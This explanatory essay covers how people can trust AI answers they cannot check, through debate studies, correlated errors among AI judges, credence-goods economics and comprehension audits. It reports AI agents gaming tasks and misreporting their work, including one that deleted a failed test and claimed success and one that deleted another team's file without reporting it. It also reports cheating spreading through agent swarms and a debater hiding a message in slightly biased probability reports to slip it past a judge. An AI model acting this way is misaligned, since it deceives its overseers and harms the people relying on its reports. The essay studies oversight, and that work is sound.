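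These experiments did not test debates with several rounds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4 to 10 per cent more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about an unfamiliar technology, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after the debate.

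| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The rise in individual people's scores from 41 to 58 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between the two statements would give 50 per cent. A debate that only made people unsure of their earlier beliefs would therefore also have raised their scores. The exact percentages fit a group of about 92 people, which is too small for 58 per cent to be clearly better than guessing. The weighted vote gave a better result. The single adviser had to defend the false statement half the time, so it is a weak comparison for ordinary use, where a model usually gives its best answer.

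Debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people explained 196 of their verdicts in debates where one side used an argument designed to exploit a bias. They sided with that debater 62 per cent of the time, and none of the types of evidence they said they relied on protected them.

Developers could also use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a format in which one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies and an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, it gave the first evidence that training with debate makes models cheat less than ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment they cite, debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit their judge. All such methods may become harder to use as models get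 stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests on four games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, instead of arguing for opposite sides. This gives them less reason to mislead the judge, provided that they really are cooperating.

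### Right verdicts and chosen evidence

A judge may reach the right verdict and still learn something the debater wanted to convey for other reasons. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can truthfully prove that it is while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody argues against that suggestion because the judge did not ask about the cause.

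This problem has been analysed mathematically in a form of debate where one debater reports a probability at each step and the other can object if it is too far off. Honest estimates vary a little, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The reporting debater can use this tolerance to make every report slightly too high if some hidden fact is true, or slightly too low if it is false. No single report is far enough off to lose the debate, but over many rounds the reports together reveal more and more about the hidden fact.

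Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also object to the average error over recent rounds. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, so with 100 rounds the judge can enforce a limit ten times as strict, though this requires more checking. Their result shows that a debate can convey such a message, but they tested no human judges, so it doesn't show that the message would change what a person believes.

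### A vulnerability that did not exist

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that during a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 AI agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist. They included reviewers whose job was to attack the findings. Ten agents examined this supposed vulnerability in particular, including a more senior model acting as arbiter, and all ten confirmed it.

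They thought that OpenSSL's code for encrypted messages allowed a Bleichenbacher attack. In this attack, the attacker intercepts a message and sends many altered copies to the system that can decrypt it. Decryption should produce a key with padding in a fixed format. If the system responds differently when an altered copy happens to have valid padding, the attacker can gradually work out the original key.

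All the agents assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. That is true only of the original message. An altered copy with valid padding produces a wrong key and then fails a later check in the same way as a copy with invalid padding, so the attacker cannot tell the two apart. A fresh copy of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which disproved the finding.

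The agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, instructed to look for ways to make the flaw more serious, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting a security flaw. Tests can also be wrong. One program written to demonstrate a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL had detected its own calculation rather than a leak from the library. But a person can inspect and rerun a test, whereas ten more similar agents would probably have repeated the same assumption.

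### What independent checking would require

Two checkers are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply as much information as n judges with correlation r:

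n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

These ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 4.6, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Other studies have had similar results. According to Agarwal, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different kind of AI judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

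*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two people who gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistake in reasoning.

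Checking an answer with a different company's model is a reasonable start but not enough. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a file-system library, a second company's model found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the first company's models had approved. The small overlap in Echo's study also suggests that different models often find different flaws. But they can still make the same mistake about how encryption works if they learned it from the same sources.

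Checkers should also work without seeing each other's reasoning. Agarwal gave some reviewers only the claim, so that they would not adopt the first agent's assumptions. Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. When Carro and colleagues had groups of similar AI judges deliberate, members of a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than members of a wrong minority corrected theirs. In groups of different models, members of a wrong minority were the more likely to switch.

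The best way to make checks independent is to base them on different kinds of evidence. For example, OpenSSL's behaviour in the test did not depend on what any model had learned about encryption.

### Where the three requests end

A debate about a proof can end with one disputed step. A specialist can check that step without reading 199 pages, but a requester who knows little mathematics may not be able to. Proofs are also unstable in the technical sense, because they usually depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for less exact ones. A critic could still help check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, which the kernel cannot do. In Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a critic could point out that it allows zeros, and anyone can confirm that 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

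When reviewers disagree about a specific security flaw, a test can settle the matter, as it did for OpenSSL. If no reviewer finds a flaw, they have no specific flaw to debate. Splitting the clean report into a claim that each function is safe does not help much, because one unsafe function makes the whole report wrong. For a program with 5,000 functions, ρ would be 5,000. The reviewers can still argue about smaller facts, such as whether one of them opened the file that handles payments, which a person can check in the log.

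A debate between two models could not settle whether a molecule will block its target, because that depends on a measurement nobody has made. Other disputes are easier to resolve. If one model argues that a very similar molecule damaged patients' livers, the requester can look up the trial. A debate might also identify the measurement whose result the models disagree about most, so that a laboratory could make it first.

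## Relying on an answer that has not been checked

A requester who cannot check an answer but still has to decide whether to use it has to rely on reasons from outside the answer. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, and evaluating the process that produced it. The process includes the AI and how its developers made it. His example is a string theory textbook written by professors. A physicist can judge its accuracy by reading it, but most other people can only ask who wrote it and how.

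Most evaluation combines evidence from the work itself with evidence about whoever produced it. Carlsmith points out that researchers reviewing a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the reviewer has to rely more on the output. A requester who cannot judge the output therefore has little basis for deciding whether to trust it.

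Carlsmith takes evaluating the process to mean predicting how an AI's behaviour will carry over from work that people can check well to work that they can't. Researchers can study how the AI behaves in many situations, or look inside it for the causes of its behaviour. Requesters can seldom do either, so they depend on other people's tests.

### Track records

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should not. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team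 was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to matter when choosing a model, but smaller gaps mean less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent, which would mislead someone whose task resembled that scenario.

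Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If a model cheated independently on 0.8 per cent of tasks, someone who gave it 100 tasks would have about a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one result that involved cheating. The rates also leave out errors that don't involve cheating.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports a common reason for taking such results seriously. Research that Anthropic published in August, which Faisal mentions, gives this reason some support. It agrees with the company's 2025 finding that learning to cheat in training can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. A record of cheating is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one is weaker evidence because a model's behaviour can change with the setting.

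Someone who knows only how a model behaves alone could be badly wrong about how it will behave in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When they saw a cheat that had passed the check, 94 per cent cheated too. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, the rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

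Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. But The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that leading models from both companies took banned shortcuts in British cybersecurity tests. All five models in those tests cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, used a language model to search the records for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

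Records of real use may be a better guide than either test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. However, such a study can count only the false reports that a person or program can recognise.

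A good record is weakest as evidence against deliberate deception. Carelessness or a habit of cutting corners will probably show up on small tasks, but a model that was trying to earn trust would behave well on every task it expected people to check. Carlsmith accepts that such a model could distort the behavioural evidence, which is one reason he wants researchers to look inside models as well.

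### Car repairs, medicine and AI suppliers

People had this problem long before AI. A driver may never know whether their car needed the new part a garage installed. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence goods for services like car repair, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after receiving them. Economists contrast them with experience goods, such as wine, which buyers can judge after trying them.

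The seller of a credence good can cheat by doing too little, by doing more than the buyer needs, or by charging for work not done. An AI doing a security review could similarly stop early, recommend needless changes, or bill for a search that never happened. Such cheating seems to be common among human sellers. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a US government survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

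To find out which safeguards help, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers. In car-repair terms, each buyer had either a minor or a major fault, and only the seller could tell which. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only a minor fault. A major repair cost 6 points and fixed either fault. A repair that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer. A seller who charged 8 points for a major repair but did only a minor one made 6 points instead of 2.

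The researchers varied four conditions. Liability meant that the seller had to do a repair that worked. Verifiability meant that the buyer could see which repair the seller had done, so the seller had to charge the price for that repair. Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition meant that buyers could choose among several sellers. The table gives the results without reputation or competition.

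| | Neither | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who agreed to trade | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Major faults given only a minor repair | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Liability made a large difference, but verifiability made almost none, although in theory it should have worked equally well. A seller could have charged 6 points for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, making 4 points either way, and buyers would have known that the seller had no reason to choose the wrong repair. Only about 4 per cent of the prices gave the seller the same profit on both repairs. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which left the seller 4 points for a minor repair and only 2 for a major one.

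Reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 63 per cent when there was no other safeguard, but it had little effect on efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers without liability still often did too little. With no safeguards at all, 27 per cent of sellers still did the right repair every time, but buyers could not identify them in advance.

The experiment's rules made an inadequate repair impossible, so its results show what liability can do when it works perfectly. In real life, someone has to notice the failure, show who caused it and obtain compensation. This is easiest when a car won't start, whereas a gap in a proof might go unnoticed for years. If attackers broke into a program after a review reported no flaws, the owner would know something went wrong but might struggle to show that a competent review would have found the flaw.

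AI suppliers also tend to make users responsible for checking answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that commercial chatbots come with warnings that they can make mistakes and advice to check what they produce. A requester who cannot judge the answer cannot follow that advice. The requester could instead buy the work from a company that uses AI but accepts contractual responsibility for the result. The company would then have a reason to have its own experts check the answer, though it could not pay for a loss much larger than its assets and insurance.

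Liability affects an AI only through the people who train and sell it, since a model has no money to lose. That is probably good enough if they can detect bad answers, but if they can't judge the answers either, liability mainly decides who pays for the mistakes.

The other safeguards also have equivalents. A log of the files a security reviewer opened is a form of verifiability, because it shows what work the reviewer did, though not whether it was enough. Public cheating rates help suppliers build reputations and give buyers more information than those in the experiment had, who knew only their own experience. But a reputation based on customer satisfaction rewards convincing errors, because customers who cannot judge an answer won't complain about it.

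### Weighing the gain against the loss

Someone can sensibly use an answer that is probably wrong, if being wrong costs little, and refuse one that is very probably right. Let p be the chance that the answer is good, G the gain from using it if it is good, and L the loss from using it if it is bad, both compared with not using it. The requester should use the answer if

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which is the same as

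p > L / (G + L).

Suppose a clinic asks an AI whether its new booking software is secure, and the AI reports no serious flaws. As in the earlier example, the AI misses a tenth of serious flaws and there is still a 29 per cent chance that the software has one, so p is 71 per cent. The clinic could first run the software for a month on a separate machine with invented patients. If attackers got in, staff would wipe the machine and restore a backup. Or the clinic could immediately put the records of 20,000 real patients online, but nobody could recall those records after a leak. The table uses invented sums and assumes that attackers would exploit any serious flaw.

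| | Invented patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the software is secure | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| Loss if it is not | £3,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Chance of security needed to justify use | 60% | 97.6% |
| Average result if the chance is 71% | £550 gain | £544,500 loss |

The same report justifies the first use but not the second. Better testing of the reviewer might not change this. If the reviewer had found all of 300 planted flaws, p would be about 96 per cent, which is still too low for the real records. The result also depends on how often attackers exploit serious flaws. If they exploited only one in ten, the chance of avoiding a leak with the original report would be 97.1 per cent, just below the threshold, and finding all 300 planted flaws would raise it to 99.6 per cent.

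The rule is hard to apply because a requester who cannot judge the answer seldom knows p. They can still calculate the threshold first and then ask whether any evidence they have could raise p that far. The clinic would need to be nearly certain before using real records, and a persuasive report from a reviewer with an unknown miss rate cannot provide that certainty. The requester's own impression of the answer should usually change p only slightly.

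The rule can also lead to bad decisions for two other reasons. The loss may fall on someone else, as it would on the clinic's patients, so the clinic has to count their loss as well as its own. And p may depend on the stakes. If a model behaved well only when a failure would do little harm, estimating p from its record on small tasks would give too high a value for the large one.

### Limiting what a bad answer can do

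A requester who cannot raise p may be able to reduce L. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by the harm described. In about 79 per cent, the harm was negligible or the loss was recoverable. Another 17 per cent described losses that took significant effort or expense to recover, and 3.4 per cent described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people probably post worse incidents more readily, so the figures are a poor measure of the risk of a typical task. They do suggest that a backup would make many agent failures tolerable.

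A small trial helps if a bad answer would visibly fail during the trial. In the clinic's trial month, staff would notice if the software lost appointments. The month would reveal much less about security, since attackers have little reason to break into a machine that holds only invented patient records. Trials of a new battery material have the same limitation if the material fails only after years of charging.

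Some steps are reversible only for a while. A mathematician can easily withdraw a false theorem the next day, but once other people have built on it, those people have to find and repair everything that depends on it. The requester therefore benefits from delaying any use that others will rely on, even when the first use is harmless.

A second source can raise p, depending on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the clinic hires another reviewer, who also misses a tenth of serious flaws and finds none. If the two reviewers miss flaws independently, the chance of a flaw falls from 29 to about 4 per cent. If the second reviewer misses half of the flaws that the first one missed, it falls only to about 17 per cent. Neither result would justify putting the real records online under the first set of assumptions, so the clinic would do better to reduce the loss, for example by putting only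 names and appointment times online.

### Plans that could secure the world

These limits don't help with a use that is large and irreversible by nature. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the most important use of advanced AI would be of this kind. He expected someone to eventually build an AI that kills everyone, unless someone else first prevented it with a drastic action that he called a pivotal act. He claimed that no AI output powerful enough for a pivotal act is one that people could check and then use safely.

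People don't currently know how to carry out such an act, so Yudkowsky reasons that an AI's plan for one would have to use something the AI had worked out and people had not. People relying on their own knowledge therefore could not foresee all of the plan's effects. He thinks an AI whose plans people could fully predict would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

Paul Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim was probably wrong and stated much too confidently, because verifying a result is far easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development. He also argued that safety does not require one decisive act, because AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by contributing to alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned systems are dangerous.

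Yudkowsky's argument has a gap, because people can sometimes check an AI's answer even when they did not know how to find it, as with the factors of RSA-896 or the Jacobian map. But a plan is harder to check than a result in arithmetic or algebra, because its quality depends on everything it causes in the world. It is more like the molecule, whose notation does not show what it will do to the liver, but unlike the molecule, it cannot be tested on a few volunteers first. If safety did require one such plan, Yudkowsky would probably be right that people could not check it well enough.

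The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether people can divide the work into pieces they can test along the way. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. He wants to begin with AI systems that are about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, because the work of such systems should be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. They would concentrate on research that experiments or formal methods can test, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating everything else.

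Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as overall safety strategies and arguments about threats that nobody can yet test. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and in similar fields, such as philosophy and politics, they have often disagreed for centuries. He expects that safe superintelligence will need some of it. If he is right, Christiano's gradual approach would still lead to a few large decisions that rest on arguments nobody could test in advance, though that is better than having to trust one enormous plan.

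### Whether the person is still in charge

Someone who asks an AI for a plan and carries it out without being able to judge it still chooses the goal and can refuse to act or stop halfway. These are real powers, and a patient who agrees to an operation has much the same ones. But the patient relies on a surgeon who could lose their licence, and on other surgeons who could recognise bad work.

One measure of the person's control over the plan is how much more likely they are to approve a good plan than a bad one. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answers accepted right ones only slightly more often than wrong ones. Someone who judges plans that badly has little influence on whether the approved plan is good, and someone who approves every plan has none.

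Mitchell and colleagues argue that even people who start with the necessary skill tend to lose control. An agent's user has to pursue a goal while supervising the agent, often by approving one step after another. They get tired and stop paying attention to what they approve. As the agent does more of the work, they also get less practice at it, so they are least prepared to intervene when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later systems on the careless approvals.

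Their position paper draws mainly on other people's studies, and some of its evidence about agents is early, but interviews with programmers fit its argument. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company, who regularly used coding agents. Because the agents' code was difficult to review, some developers had begun to treat passing the tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The developers were experienced, and the researchers expect others to find the work harder.

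Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow users down at important moments, staff rotation, training in how to recognise fatigue, and work that maintains people's skills. These measures could help an expert stay in charge, but they would do little for someone who never had the expertise.

A stricter proposal would stop the work when nobody understands it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies it to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The paper cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. "Leading" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. That person need not understand how the result works, and Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written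 work without understanding it "meaningless".

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, study it, and then question the group responsible. The group has to explain the work without help from an AI, much as a student defends a thesis. It must show that it thoroughly understands the design and how the implementation behaves, and that it knows the findings well. It doesn't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows. If the group fails, it must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend its permission to release anything.

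Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem but will often miss an isolated one. If nobody understood 10 per cent of a company's projects, an audit of 20 projects chosen at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 18 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to take more care if they know an audit is possible, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

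The proposal is untested, and an audit would measure whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is correct. A team could explain its work fluently and still share the AI's mistake, particularly if it had learned the explanation from the AI. An audit would still make it much harder for a company to release something that none of its staff could explain.

Applying the same standard to the three requests would prevent many uses that seem reasonable. A requester who could not explain a proof would fail the audit even if a kernel had accepted the proof, and few patients could explain their medicine. Requiring comprehension makes more sense where the loss would be large and irreversible and no independent test exists. A requester without the expertise could still meet the standard by finding a person who understood the answer and would take responsibility for it. If no such person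 exists, the requester can still decide whether to take the risk, but the AI will have made nearly all the other decisions.
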